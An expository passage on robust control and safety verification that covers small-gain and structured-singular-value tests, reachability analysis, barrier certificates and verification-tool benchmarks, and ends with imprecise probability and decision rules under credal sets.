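The small-gain theorem leads to the same condition, because a signal that leaves Δ returns around the loop multiplied by −WT. The condition is also necessary for this model set. If |WT| reaches 1 at some frequency, the set contains a Δ that makes WΔT equal to −1 there, and an oscillation at that frequency can continue forever.

In the reactor, T has a size of 5/√(16 + ω²) at frequency ω, in radians per minute. It peaks at 1.25 when ω = 0, so raising the target by 1 degree eventually raises the temperature by 1.25 degrees. If W is the same at every frequency, the loop tolerates any relative error below 1/1.25, or 80%. This agrees with the earlier calculation, in which cooling could lose up to 80% of its effect, but also covers errors in timing. At exactly 80%, the reactor's temperature no longer returns to its target.

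### H-infinity synthesis

The test evaluates an existing controller. H-infinity synthesis searches for a stabilising controller that makes the peak as low as possible. Suppose the relative error in the reactor's model is up to 40% for slow signals and grows with frequency, following W = 0.4 + 0.1s, where s = iω and i is the square root of −1. If the controller cools by kx instead of 5x, |WT| is 0.4k/(k − 1) for very slow signals, approaches 0.1k for very fast ones, and lies between these values at all other frequencies.

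| Cooling gain k | Very slow signals | Very fast signals | Peak of \|WT\| |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 9 | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 12 | 0.44 | 1.20 | 1.20 |

With k = 2, the controller only just overcomes the reactor's own growth, so it needs the cooling to work nearly as well as expected. With k = 12, it fails the test because it reacts too strongly to fast signals, where the model is poor. The best choice is k = 5, for which the stability guarantee would hold even if errors were almost twice as large as W allows.

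More complicated linear controllers cannot do better. Every controller that stabilises this reactor has T = 1 at s = 1, which corresponds to the reactor's own rate of growth, and W is 0.5 there. By the maximum modulus principle, the peak of |WT| must therefore be at least 0.5. The same argument shows that no linear controller can guarantee stability for this reactor if the relative error may reach 100% at every frequency. The set would then include a plant whose cooling does nothing, which no controller could stabilise.

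If a plant is stable by itself, a controller that does nothing brings the peak down to zero. Designers therefore also limit the sensitivity S = 1/(1 + L), the share of a disturbance that remains in the output. Since S + T = 1, S and T cannot both be small at the same frequency. If the relative error may be 200%, the size of T must stay below 0.5, so the size of S is more than 0.5 and feedback cannot remove even half of a disturbance at that frequency. Designers usually compromise by keeping S small at low frequencies, where the model is accurate, and T small at high frequencies.

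Zames turned this kind of design into an optimisation problem in 1981. Earlier optimal methods minimised the response to a disturbance with a known spectrum, whereas he minimised the worst response over a set of disturbances. He also proved that uncertainty about the plant reduces feedback's ability to counter disturbances. *Feedback, minimax sensitivity, and optimal robustness* (Zames and Francis, 1983) used a weighted H-infinity norm to measure both the effect of disturbances and robustness to changes in the plant. Software now solves the general linear problem by repeatedly adjusting a target level and solving two matrix equations to check whether any controller achieves it.

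### Several perturbations at once

A real system may have errors in several places, such as its motors, sensors and mass. Engineers can collect them into one matrix Δ, with a separate block for each error and zeros everywhere else. A second matrix, M, describes how the rest of the system connects the blocks. The gain of a matrix is its largest singular value, which is the greatest factor by which it can lengthen a vector. The small-gain test still works, but it ignores the zeros in Δ, so it also covers perturbations that cannot occur.

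Take the matrix

M = | 0 10 |
    | 0.1 0 |

with two independent perturbations, δ₁ and δ₂. The largest singular value of M is 10, so the plain small-gain test guarantees stability only for perturbations smaller than 0.1. Now follow a signal around the loop. M multiplies the output of δ₁ by 0.1 and passes it to δ₂. It then multiplies the output of δ₂ by 10 and passes it back to δ₁. A complete trip multiplies the signal by

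0.1 × δ₂ × 10 × δ₁ = δ₁δ₂.

For the signal to sustain itself, δ₁δ₂ must equal 1, which is impossible if both are smaller than 1. The two perturbations can therefore be up to ten times as large as the plain test allows. The plain test has a lower limit because it also counts a perturbation of size 0.1 that sends the signal meant for δ₁ to where the output of δ₂ belongs, even though the two components are not linked. If the entries of M were 1,000 and 0.001, the plain test would allow only perturbations below 0.001, while the true limit would still be 1.

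Testing one perturbation at a time has the opposite fault, because it can miss instability that the perturbations cause together. If either δ₁ or δ₂ is zero, the other can be as large as it likes without causing instability, but the system is unstable when both equal 1. In *Analysis of feedback systems with structured uncertainties* (1982), Doyle studied a system with one perturbation at the plant's input and another at its output. The system could tolerate either perturbation alone up to a size of 1, but both together only up to about 0.1.

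The structured singular value, written μ, gives the exact limit. Packard and Doyle (1993), in *The Complex Structured Singular Value*, define it as

μ(M) = 1 / (size of the smallest Δ with the given structure for which det(I − MΔ) = 0),

or 0 if there is no such Δ. The determinant is zero exactly when a signal can sustain itself around the loop. In the example, det(I − MΔ) = 1 − δ₁δ₂, so μ is 1. For a linear system with fixed properties, M is a frequency response, so μ has a value at each frequency, and the guarantee covers all perturbations smaller than 1 divided by the highest of these values. The perturbations must also be linear and have fixed properties. If they vary over time, a stricter test is necessary.

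μ depends heavily on the assumed structure, meaning which entries can vary and which must vary together. Doyle computed μ for one three-by-three matrix under five different structures and got values from 4.65 to 102.8.

Engineers can also treat a performance requirement as a perturbation. Suppose the error must never be larger than the disturbance that causes it. Engineers can add a fictitious perturbation of size up to 1 that feeds the error back in as a disturbance. If the enlarged loop is stable for every such perturbation, the converse of the small-gain argument shows that the error stays within its limit. Doyle, Wall and Stein (1982), in *Performance and robustness analysis for structured uncertainty*, used μ to measure performance in this way without adding further conservatism.

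### Computing the structured singular value

Computing μ exactly is NP-hard in general, so engineers compute an upper and a lower bound. The upper bound provides the guarantee. For example, if μ is at most 2, no perturbation smaller than 0.5 can make the system unstable. The lower bound usually comes with a specific perturbation that does make the system unstable, so when the two bounds are close, the guaranteed range is nearly as large as it can be.

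The simplest upper bound is the largest singular value of M, which gives the plain small-gain test. Changing units can tighten this bound. Measuring both the input and the output of δ₁ in units ten times as large leaves δ₁ unchanged but makes both nonzero entries of M equal to 1. The largest singular value is then also 1, the exact value of μ. Packard and Doyle explain that finding the best units is a convex problem, so an algorithm cannot get stuck at a solution that is only locally best.

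This bound is always exact if there are at most three blocks and none of them has to repeat another. With more blocks, there can be a gap. Doyle compared the two bounds on more than 50,000 randomly generated matrices with three to ten rows, and the lower bound was never less than about 95% of the upper one. For matrices constructed to make the gap large, the ratio fell to about 85%. The random tests suggest that the gap is usually small, but they don't limit it for a particular machine.

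Unknown physical quantities such as mass are harder to treat. They are real numbers, whereas the perturbations in this theory can be complex, which means they can also shift a signal in time. Allowing complex values is safe but includes plants that cannot exist. Restricting the values to real numbers gives a sharper result but can make the computation much harder. Methods that repeatedly divide the ranges of the unknown quantities into smaller pieces can handle problems with up to about a hundred unknowns.

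Designing a controller to minimise μ is harder than computing μ for a given controller. Packard and Doyle report that nobody had found a convex method even for minimising the upper bound on μ. Engineers commonly alternate between finding the best controller for fixed units and finding the best units for that controller. This often gives good designs but may not find the best one.

### Neural networks in the loop

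Many newer controllers contain neural networks. Engineers know every weight of a trained network, but the network may be too complicated to analyse exactly. They can instead treat it as a perturbation and prove stability for every function that satisfies some limit. This is typically a limit on the Lipschitz constant, which is the largest change in output per unit change in input. The constant acts as a gain, so the small-gain theorem applies.

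*Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (Wang, Seiler and colleagues, 2026) explains that reducing a network to one number keeps the test small however deep the network is, but discards information about how the network and plant interact, so the result can be very cautious. More detailed tests keep that information, but they grow with the total number of neurons. The paper's method keeps some of the information in a test whose size depends only on the widths of the last two layers. It also allows a separate perturbation for parts of the plant that the model leaves out, so a designer can check a large network and an uncertain plant together.

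In *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training*, Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak (2026) train the controller and its proof together. An algorithm looks for states, disturbances and perturbations that violate the requirement, and training adjusts the controller to remove the violations. After training, a verification program divides the set of states into boxes and computes bounds on each. It analyses the network and the plant's known equations directly and uses a norm bound only for what is unknown, such as a plant gain between 1 − a and 1 + a for some margin a.

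In two simulated examples, this method certified regions up to 78 times larger than those from an older test that also replaced the known nonlinear parts with bounds. Much of the older test's conservatism therefore came from that replacement, not from uncertainty about the plant. The new guarantee still requires a correct bound on the unknown part, and it holds only for disturbances of limited size and starting states inside the certified region.

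## How can one prove that a system under bounded disturbances never reaches a bad state?

A stable system can still pass through a dangerous state before it settles. For example, a reactor that always returns to its target temperature may first get hot enough to burst a pipe. To rule this out, engineers compute a set that contains every state the system can reach under any disturbance within stated limits, and check that the set contains no bad state. Or they look for a boundary that no such disturbance can push the system across.

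### Reachable sets

Suppose that a system follows the equation

x′ = f(x, u, w).

Here x is the state, usually a list of numbers such as positions and speeds, and x′ is its rate of change. The control signal u comes from a policy. The disturbance w may take any value in a bounded set W and may change at any time. For a drone, w might be the wind, and W all winds of up to 10 metres per second.

The reachable set up to time T consists of every state the system can be in at some moment between 0 and T, given a permitted starting state and a disturbance that stays in W. Each disturbance history gives one deterministic environment model, so the model set is infinite. The system is safe up to time T in all of these models exactly when the reachable set contains no bad state. Simulation cannot prove safety, because even a million simulated flights may miss a sequence of gusts that causes a crash.

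For most systems, nobody can compute the reachable set exactly. *Inner-approximate Reachability Computation via Zonotopic Boundary Analysis* (2024) notes that the problem is undecidable for many systems, especially nonlinear ones, which means that no algorithm can always solve it. Engineers therefore compute a sound overapproximation, a larger set that is sure to contain the reachable set. If the larger set contains no bad state, the reachable set doesn't either. If it does contain one, the result is inconclusive, because the system may never reach that state. An inner approximation contains only states that the system can reach, so if it contains a bad state, the system is unsafe.

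### An example with one variable

Consider a system with a single variable that changes in steps:

next x = 0.9x + w, with w between −0.1 and 0.1.

If x is between −r and r now, it will be between −(0.9r + 0.1) and 0.9r + 0.1 after one step. For r = 1, the new limit is also 1, so a system that starts in [−1, 1] never leaves it. If the bad states begin at 1.2, such a system never reaches them. If x starts at 0, the successive limits are 0.1, 0.19 and 0.271, approaching 1. If x starts at 5, the upper limits are 4.6, 4.24 and 3.916, and the distance above 1 shrinks by 10% at each step.

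No smaller interval works, because a disturbance that stays at 0.1 pushes x arbitrarily close to 1. If w were instead drawn uniformly and independently at each step, x would rarely leave [−0.4, 0.4]. The guarantee needs the wider interval because it also covers disturbances such as a steady wind or a biased sensor.

### Propagating sets, and the wrapping effect

With several variables, reachable sets can have complicated shapes, and a program needs to describe them with a manageable number of values. The simplest description is a box, which gives an interval for each variable, but boxes can make errors build up quickly.

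Suppose a system with two variables and no disturbance rotates its state by 45 degrees about the origin at each step, and the starting states form an upright square centred on the origin. After one step, the square stands on a corner, and the smallest upright box around it is √2 times as wide as the original square. If the program rotates this box and draws a new upright box around the result, the width grows by a factor of √2 again. After ten steps, the box is 32 times as wide as the original square, but the true set has the same size and position as at the start. This build-up of error is called the wrapping effect.

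Zonotopes avoid the problem in this example. A zonotope has a centre c and a list of vectors g₁, …, gₚ, called generators, and contains every point

c + α₁g₁ + … + αₚgₚ, with each α between −1 and 1.

A square of width 2 centred on the origin has generators (1, 0) and (0, 1). A program can rotate the square exactly by rotating its generators. If the possible values of a disturbance also form a zonotope, the program can add the disturbance exactly by adding the two centres and joining the two lists of generators, but the list gets longer. If each step adds two generators, the set has 2,002 after 1,000 steps. Programs therefore occasionally replace a zonotope with a slightly larger one that has fewer generators, which brings back a little of the wrapping effect.

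A zonotope is easy to check against a limit on one variable. The variable's largest value is its value at the centre plus the sum of the absolute values of its entries in the generators. A similar formula gives the set's extent in any other direction.

In continuous time, the program must also cover the moments between steps. For a linear system, it can enclose every state reachable during a short first step in a set, then move that set forward in time. Shorter steps are more precise, but more of them are needed. Bjørn, Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Reachability Analysis of Linear Continuous Systems with Property-Driven Time-Step Adaptation*, use long steps while the set is far from the bad states. When a check fails, their algorithm goes back one step and tries again with half the step length. On an ordinary desktop computer, it verified a system with 578 variables in 2.6 seconds,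 compared with 123 and 688 seconds for two methods with fixed steps. Saving this time does not weaken the proof, because if the algorithm fails even at its shortest step, the same method with short steps throughout would have failed too.

The coefficients of the equations can also be uncertain. *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with Optimal Input Design* (2026) multiplies a whole set of linear models by the current set of states and then adds the disturbance. Suppose that the next x is ax, where a is between 0.8 and 0.9 and x is between 1 and 3. The next x is then between 0.8 and 2.7. To compute this with zonotopes, write a = 0.85 + 0.05β and x = 2 + α, with α and β between −1 and 1. The product is

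1.7 + 0.85α + 0.1β + 0.05αβ.

A zonotope cannot represent the product αβ, so the method treats it as an independent variable between −1 and 1. The lower limit becomes 0.7 instead of 0.8. The result is still sound, but enlargements like this can accumulate. *Sparse Polynomial Zonotopes* (2019) describes a more general kind of set that can represent these products.

For nonlinear systems, a program typically replaces the equations with a linear or polynomial approximation near the current set and adds a bound on the error. The error grows with the size of the set, so the program may have to split a large starting set into many small ones and follow each separately.

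### A game between controller and disturbance

Set propagation checks a given policy. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability instead finds the states from which some policy can guarantee safety, along with such a policy. It treats the problem as a game in which the controller acts to keep the system out of the bad states and the disturbance acts to force it into them.

Let ℓ(x) be a function that is positive at good states and negative at bad ones, such as the signed distance to the set of bad states. Let V(x, t) be the lowest value that ℓ takes between time t and a final time T, starting from state x, when the controller maximizes that value and the disturbance minimizes it. If V is positive, the controller can guarantee safety until T. From states where V is negative, the disturbance can force a failure however good the controller is.

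In discrete time, where f gives the next state, V satisfies

V(x, t) = min{ℓ(x), max over u of min over w of V(f(x, u, w), t + 1)}.

This resembles the robust Bellman equation, but it keeps the lowest value along the way instead of adding up rewards. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) gives the version without a disturbance or a final time. In continuous time, the corresponding condition is the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation:

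min{ℓ(x) − V, ∂V/∂t + max over u of min over w of ∇V · f(x, u, w)} = 0, with V(x, T) = ℓ(x).

The second expression in the braces is the rate at which V changes along the system's path when both sides play their best. Either this rate is zero, because the lowest value of ℓ is still to come, or V equals ℓ(x), because ℓ is at its lowest now. A solver starts from the known values at time T and works backwards. In 2005, Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin published a formulation for such games that *HJ-Gauss* (2026) and other recent work still use.

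In the reactor from the previous section, a deviation of x degrees grows at x degrees per minute without cooling. Suppose the controller can heat or cool by at most 1 degree per minute, a disturbance can do so by at most 0.2, and a deviation of 2 degrees is dangerous. At a deviation of 0.8, full cooling balances the reactor's growth and the worst disturbance, because 0.8 + 0.2 − 1 = 0. Any excess above 0.8 can grow 20-fold in three minutes, even with full cooling. The disturbance can thus force the reactor from a deviation of 0.86 to 2 degrees within three minutes, so a controller that waited until the deviation was close to 2 would act far too late.

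The usual way to solve the equation is to store V at every point of a grid, but the memory required grows exponentially with the number of variables. With 100 values per variable, two variables need 10,000 points, six need a trillion, and the twelve variables of a simple drone model need 10²⁴. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (Feng, Sahin and colleagues, 2026) instead trains neural networks to approximate V, and reports accurate results on problems with up to 80 dimensions.

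A learned approximation of V does not prove safety, however, because a small error may turn a negative value positive. *From Global to Local* (Smith, Deglurkar and colleagues, 2026) warns that learned approximations can make the safe set too large. It therefore constructs a smaller set and certifies it with sampled scenarios. This gives a probabilistic guarantee, which is weaker than one that covers every state and every disturbance.

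### Invariant sets and barrier certificates

A set of states is invariant if no permitted disturbance can take the system out of it. In discrete time, this means f(x, u, w) is in the set for every x in the set and every w in W, where u is the policy's action at x. If an invariant set contains all the starting states and no bad ones, the system never reaches a bad state, because every step that starts in the set also ends in it. The interval [−1, 1] in the one-variable example is such a set.

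A barrier certificate is a function B of the state that marks the edge of an invariant set. It must meet three conditions:

1. B(x) ≤ 0 at every starting state.
2. B(x) > 0 at every bad state.
3. Wherever B(x) = 0, B is falling under every disturbance, which means that ∇B(x) · f(x, u, w) < 0 for every w in W.

To see why these conditions imply safety, suppose the system got from a starting state to a bad one. B changes continuously, so there would be a last moment before then when B was zero. Immediately afterwards B would be positive, so it could not have been falling at that moment, which contradicts the third condition. This holds however the disturbance varies over time, as long as it stays in W.

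Take a system that spirals towards the origin:

x₁′ = −x₁ + 3x₂ + w₁
x₂′ = −3x₁ − x₂ + w₂

Suppose that the disturbance (w₁, w₂) has a length of at most 0.5, the system starts within a distance of 1 from the origin, and the bad states are those more than 1.2 away. Let B = x₁² + x₂² − 1. The terms with the coefficient 3 cancel, and the rate of change of B is

−2(x₁² + x₂²) + 2(x₁w₁ + x₂w₂).

Where B = 0, the first term is −2 and the second is at most 1, so B falls at a rate of at least 1. This proves the system is safe without computing any of its paths. The choice of function matters. For example, no box centred on the origin is invariant for this system, because the rotation carries the corners outside.

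Checking this certificate took a few lines of algebra, but finding B is harder because there are infinitely many possible functions. For polynomial systems, a program can look for a polynomial B of limited degree for which each condition reduces to a sum of squares, which can never be negative. Anyone can then check the result by multiplying out the squares. If the program finds nothing, that proves nothing, because a certificate of higher degree may still exist. *Temporal Logic Control of Nonlinear Stochastic Systems with Online Performance Optimization* (Riccardi, Badings and colleagues, 2026) describes general methods for finding certificates as ongoing research.

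Barrier certificates can prove safety quickly when they exist. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Geretti, Alexandre dit Sandretto and colleagues, 2026) presents the results for nonlinear systems from an annual competition between verification tools. One tool, PRoTECT, took 4.4 seconds to find a barrier certificate for a seven-variable model of enzyme reactions. The certificate proved safety for unlimited time, although the task required only 20 time units. PRoTECT could not attempt a driving task because the car's equations contain sines and cosines. For a pair of coupled oscillators, its certificate was valid only to within a numerical tolerance of 10⁻⁷, so a fully rigorous proof would need a further check.

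An invariant can also cover a very large set of models. Another competition task involves three chemicals that turn into one another. Their rates of change sum to zero, so the total concentration stays the same whatever the reaction constants are. The theorem prover KeYmaera X proved this for all values of the constants in 0.2 seconds. Four tools that computed reachable sets took between 25 and 831 seconds to bound the total for the easiest of three choices of constants, and between 217 and 6,432 seconds for the hardest. However, their reachable sets also bound each individual concentration, which the invariant does not.

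### Turning continuous noise into probability intervals

Gaussian noise has no upper limit, so a system exposed to it could in principle end up almost anywhere. A useful guarantee must then concern the probability of staying safe. One way to obtain it is to turn the continuous system into an interval Markov decision process, which has finitely many states. Riccardi and colleagues describe the following method:

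1. Divide the continuous states into cells, none of which contains both safe and unsafe states. Each cell becomes one state of the decision process.
2. Choose a finite list of actions.
3. For each cell, action and next cell, compute the lowest and highest probability of moving to the next cell from any point in the first.
4. Find the policy with the best worst-case probability of meeting the specification, using robust value iteration.
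5. Control the real system by looking up which cell it is in and taking that cell's action.

For example, let the next x be 0.9x plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, and take the cells [0, 0.2] and [0.2, 0.4]. The probability of moving from the first cell to the second is about 0.02 if x is 0 and about 0.41 if x is 0.2, so the decision process assigns this transition the interval from 0.02 to 0.41. Cutting the first cell in half gives narrower intervals, 0.02 to 0.13 for the lower half and 0.13 to 0.41 for the upper half.

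These intervals are wide because a cell only roughly describes where the system is, not because of any doubt about the noise, whose distribution the method assumes is known. Each time the system returns to a cell, it may be at a different point and have different transition probabilities, but these always lie within the intervals. Riccardi and colleagues prove that the continuous system's probability of success therefore lies between the lowest and highest values for the interval process. If the lowest value is 0.9, the continuous system succeeds with probability at least 0.9.

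The main example is a car with three variables, two for its position and one for its heading. Its states are divided into 20 × 20 × 11 cells, or 4,400. Twelve variables with 20 divisions each would give about 4 × 10¹⁵ cells, so the computation this method needs also grows exponentially with the number of variables.

In their version, each of the car's 35 actions stands for a small range of steering and speed inputs, and the probability intervals cover the whole range. A second program can then choose any input in the range, for instance to save energy, without invalidating the guarantee. The wider intervals slightly lower the success probability the method can guarantee.

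### How large a system can tools verify?

Althoff, Carraro and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, give the competition's results for linear systems, and Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, give those for neural-network controllers. One program, CORA, took part in both categories and in the nonlinear one, which makes it possible to compare very different tasks:

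| System | State variables | What may vary | CORA's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat spreading through a block (linear) | 125,000 | One starting temperature | 1,193 s |
| Randomly generated system (linear) | 5,000 | Starting state and five inputs | 27 s |
| Beam under a changing load (linear) | 2,000 | Load, at every moment | 68 s |
| Car following a planned path (nonlinear) | 10 | Disturbances and measurement errors | 152 s |
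| Quadrotor with a neural network | 12 | Starting position and velocity | 33 s |
| Spacecraft docking with a neural network | 4 | Starting position and velocity | Not verified |

The number of variables alone is a poor measure of difficulty. The heat model is very large, but it is linear and has no disturbance, and only the initial temperature of one heated region is uncertain. A version with a million variables remained unsolved. The random systems are arguably a better guide to ordinary use, because the organisers generated them on the competition server, so nobody could tune a tool for them in advance. JuliaReach, the other participating tool, solved these systems only up to 100 variables.

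Verification can take much longer when disturbances change over time than when they are constant. For the beam with 2,000 variables, JuliaReach took 4 seconds when the load was unknown but constant, and 869 seconds when it could change at any moment. The distinction also matters when comparing tools. JuliaReach verified the car in 32 seconds, much faster than CORA, but Geretti and colleagues explain that it treated the disturbances as constant, so its proof covers a smaller set of models.

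For nonlinear systems, the size of the starting set can affect running time as much as the number of variables does. When the organisers made the enzyme model's starting set ten times as wide in each variable, CORA's running time rose from 9 to 248 seconds, and another tool, DynIbex, went from 12 to 1,820 seconds.

The neural networks in the competition are tiny by current standards. Sasaki and colleagues report that none has more than a thousand neurons or five hidden layers. The quadrotor's controller has three layers of 64 neurons. The task is to show that, over five seconds, the aircraft reaches a target height and stays near it. CORA did this in 33 seconds. CROWN-Reach took 3,466 seconds and split the starting set into 1,024 parts. JuliaReach succeeded only with a starting set one hundredth as wide in each uncertain variable.

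Most of these tasks include an uncertain starting state but no disturbance. An aircraft collision-avoidance task does require safety for every acceleration the pilot might choose, but the tools checked only fixed rules, such as always choosing the acceleration that brings the aircraft closer to the other one. The most dangerous choice each second may not be the most dangerous over ten seconds, so these results don't prove safety for every series of accelerations.

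The way a network is trained can greatly affect how long it takes to verify. In one task, a robot has to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle. CORA needed 412 seconds to verify a controller trained in the standard way, on single points, and 2.3 seconds to verify one of the same size trained on small sets of states.

The docking task has only four variables and linear spacecraft equations, but no tool has solved it. The spacecraft must obey a speed limit that depends on its distance from the target. The controller appears to work in simulations, but the set CORA computes grows until it is useless. JuliaReach could prove the requirement only after halving the range of starting velocities.

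## How should one reason and act when a belief is a set of probabilities?

The verification methods in the previous section either set limits on a disturbance without giving it probabilities, or assume that the noise distribution is known. Evidence often falls between these cases, ruling out some probabilities without singling one out. The theory of imprecise probability represents the resulting belief as a set of probability distributions. Philosophers, statisticians and economists have worked out how to bet, learn and choose with such a set, but they disagree about whether a rational person would ever need one.

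### Ellsberg's urn

An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. One ball is drawn at random, and a person can win $100 by betting on its colour. The person must choose between betting on red and betting on black, and also between betting on "red or yellow" and betting on "black or yellow".

| Bet | Lowest chance of winning | Highest chance of winning |
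|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Black | 0 | 2/3 |
| Red or yellow | 1/3 | 1 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 |

*Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961) reported that people very often choose red in the first case and "black or yellow" in the second. No single probability distribution fits both choices. The first implies that red is more probable than black, and the second implies the opposite, because yellow adds the same probability to both bets. Together, the choices violate the sure-thing principle, an axiom in Leonard Savage's theory of rational choice. This principle says that a choice between two bets should not depend on their payoff in cases where both pay the same. In each pair here, both bets pay the same when the ball is yellow.

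Ellsberg offered such choices to several leading theorists. Some followed the axioms, but others, including Savage himself, broke them and, on reflection, still wanted to keep their choices.

Comparing the worst *expected* payoffs explains the pattern, because red has the higher minimum chance of winning in the first pair and "black or yellow" has it in the second. Comparing the worst possible payoffs doesn't explain it, since any of the four bets may pay nothing. Ellsberg had in mind a milder rule, in which people act as if the worst outcomes were somewhat more likely than in their best estimates. He also met a minority who preferred the bets with unknown chances, a preference that no worst-case rule can explain.

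The choices may have another cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) cites experiments in which the pattern was rarer than people usually assume. It also cites a suggestion by Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein that people are applying a habit from ordinary life, where whoever offers a bet may have rigged it. The experiments show how people choose, but whether they are right to choose that way depends on the arguments about coherence, learning and planning below.

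### Credal sets and lower expectations

Let C be a credal set. Because credal sets are convex, C contains every mixture of its members. Let f be a bet whose payoff depends on what happens, measured in units that are all worth the same to the person. The lower and upper expectations of f are

L(f) = min of E_p(f) over all p in C,
U(f) = max of E_p(f) over all p in C = −L(−f),

where E_p(f) is the expected payoff of f under p. If f pays 1 when an event occurs and 0 otherwise, L(f) and U(f) are the event's lower and upper probabilities. For black in Ellsberg's urn, they are 0 and 2/3.

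A credal set can hold more information than a list of such intervals. In *Towards a Unified Theory of Imprecise Probability*, Walley (1999) gives the example of a football match that the home team may win, draw or lose. Someone judges that a win is no more probable than not, that a win is at least as probable as a draw, and that a draw is at least as probable as a loss. The distributions that fit these judgements form a triangle. At one corner, all three results are equally probable. At the other two, a win has probability 1/2, and the remaining half either belongs entirely to a draw or is split evenly between a draw and a loss. The probability of a win therefore lies between 1/3 and 1/2, that of a draw between 1/4 and 1/2, and that of a loss between 0 and 1/3.

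A bet that pays 1 for a win and costs 1 for a draw has a lower expectation of 0, because a win is judged to be at least as probable as a draw. Without this judgement, someone who knew only the three intervals would also have to allow for probabilities of 1/3 for a win, 1/2 for a draw and 1/6 for a loss, which would reduce the lower expectation to −1/6.

Credal sets can also arise even when the probability of each event is known exactly. If each of two alarms fails with probability 0.1 and nobody knows how the failures are related, the probability that both fail is anywhere from 0 to 0.1. Assuming independence gives 0.01, but the evidence doesn't support that assumption.

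### Coherence

Bruno de Finetti, one of the founders of the Bayesian theory of belief, identified a person's degree of belief with the price at which that person would be equally willing to buy or sell a bet. This assumes that anyone who refuses to buy at some price would be willing to sell at it. Cedric Smith questioned the assumption in 1961, and Peter Walley later built a full theory with two prices. L(f) is the upper limit of the prices a person would pay for a bet f, and U(f) is the lower limit of the prices at which they would sell it. Someone with the credal set for Ellsberg's urn would pay nothing for a bet that returns 1 if the ball is black, and would sell it only for 2/3 or more. Between those prices, they would neither buy nor sell.

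The prices must satisfy two conditions. The weaker one is that no combination of acceptable deals may lose money in every outcome. Miranda's *A survey of the theory of coherent lower previsions* illustrates this with a game-show contestant who draws a ball from an urn. One prize pays 10,000 euros for green, 5,000 for red and nothing for black. Another pays nothing for green, 5,000 for red and 9,000 for black. A contestant who pays 5,000 for the first prize and 5,500 for the second spends 10,500 but wins at most 10,000.

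The stronger condition, coherence, also requires each price to be consistent with what the other prices imply. Suppose the contestant would pay 5,000 for the first prize but would not sell the other for less than 6,000. If they buy the first prize for 5,000, they gain 5,000 with green, break even with red and lose 5,000 with black. If they sell the other for 5,000, they gain 5,000 with green, break even with red and lose only 4,000 with black, which is at least as good in every case. Anyone who accepts the purchase should therefore accept the sale, so 6,000 is too high a minimum.

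If L is defined for all bets, it is coherent exactly when it meets three conditions for all bets f and g and every number λ > 0:

1. L(f) is at least the lowest payoff of f.
2. L(λf) = λL(f).
3. L(f + g) ≥ L(f) + L(g).

Condition 3 has an inequality because f and g may have different worst distributions. In Ellsberg's urn, a bet on black and a bet on yellow each have a lower expectation of 0, but no distribution makes both colours impossible, and the two bets together have a lower expectation of 2/3.

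The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities* presents the envelope theorem: L is coherent if and only if it is the lower expectation for some set of distributions. Walley adds that each coherent L matches exactly one closed convex set of distributions. Betting consistently with separate buying and selling prices is therefore mathematically equivalent to computing worst-case expectations over a credal set.

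Coherence requires only consistency. Miranda distinguishes it from agreement with the available evidence, which a rational belief also needs. Someone can set coherent prices from a set of distributions that leaves out the true one, and the lower expectations may then be too high.

### Three decision rules

Suppose an event has a probability p between 0.3 and 0.7. Bet A pays 1 if the event occurs, and bet B pays 0.4 for certain. The expected payoff of A is p, so A is better than B for some distributions in the set and worse for others. Three rules for choosing are:

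- *Maximin:* choose the option with the highest lower expectation. This is B, because A has a lower expectation of only 0.3.
- *Maximality:* reject an option only if some single alternative has a higher expectation under every distribution in the set. This permits both A and B.
- *E-admissibility:* permit an option if it has the highest expectation under at least one distribution in the set. This also permits both, since A is best when p is 0.7 and B is best when p is 0.3.

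Maximality and E-admissibility can permit different choices when there are more than two options. The options now also include bet D, which pays 1 if the event does *not* occur and so has an expected payoff of 1 − p.

| Rule | Choosing from A and B | Choosing from A, B and D |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin | B | B |
| Maximality | A or B | A, B or D |
| E-admissibility | A or B | A or D |

Whatever p is, either A or D has an expected payoff of at least 0.5, so B is never the best of the three, and E-admissibility excludes it. Maximality keeps B because neither A nor D beats it under every distribution. Maximin picks B because the lowest expected payoff is only 0.3 for both A and D. If the person may toss a fair coin to choose between A and D, doing so has an expected payoff of 0.5 for every p, and all three rules reject B.

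Finding the E-admissible options can take more work than finding the lowest expectations. Troffaes's *Decision making under severe uncertainty & applications in classification and risk analysis* describes a company whose demand will grow with a probability between 0.5 and 0.8. New machinery would bring a profit of 440 if demand grows and 260 if it doesn't, overtime would bring 420 or 300, and doing nothing would bring 370 either way. Doing nothing is best at a probability of 0.5, and machinery is best at 0.8. Overtime isn't best at either end, but at 0.6 its expected profit is 372, against 370 for doing nothing and 368 for machinery, so it is E-admissible too. Maximin requires checking only the two ends, and doing nothing is the maximin choice.

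Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem of 1989 characterises maximin by the preferences it produces. A person's preferences satisfy their axioms exactly when there are a utility function and a closed convex set of probabilities such that the person always ranks options by their lowest expected utility. Some of the axioms are familiar from the standard theory, such as the requirement that the person can rank all options consistently. Two axioms are distinctive:

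- *Certainty independence:* mixing two options with the same sure payoff does not change which one the person prefers. The standard theory requires this for mixing with any third option.
- *Uncertainty aversion:* if two options are equally good, a mixture of them is at least as good as either.

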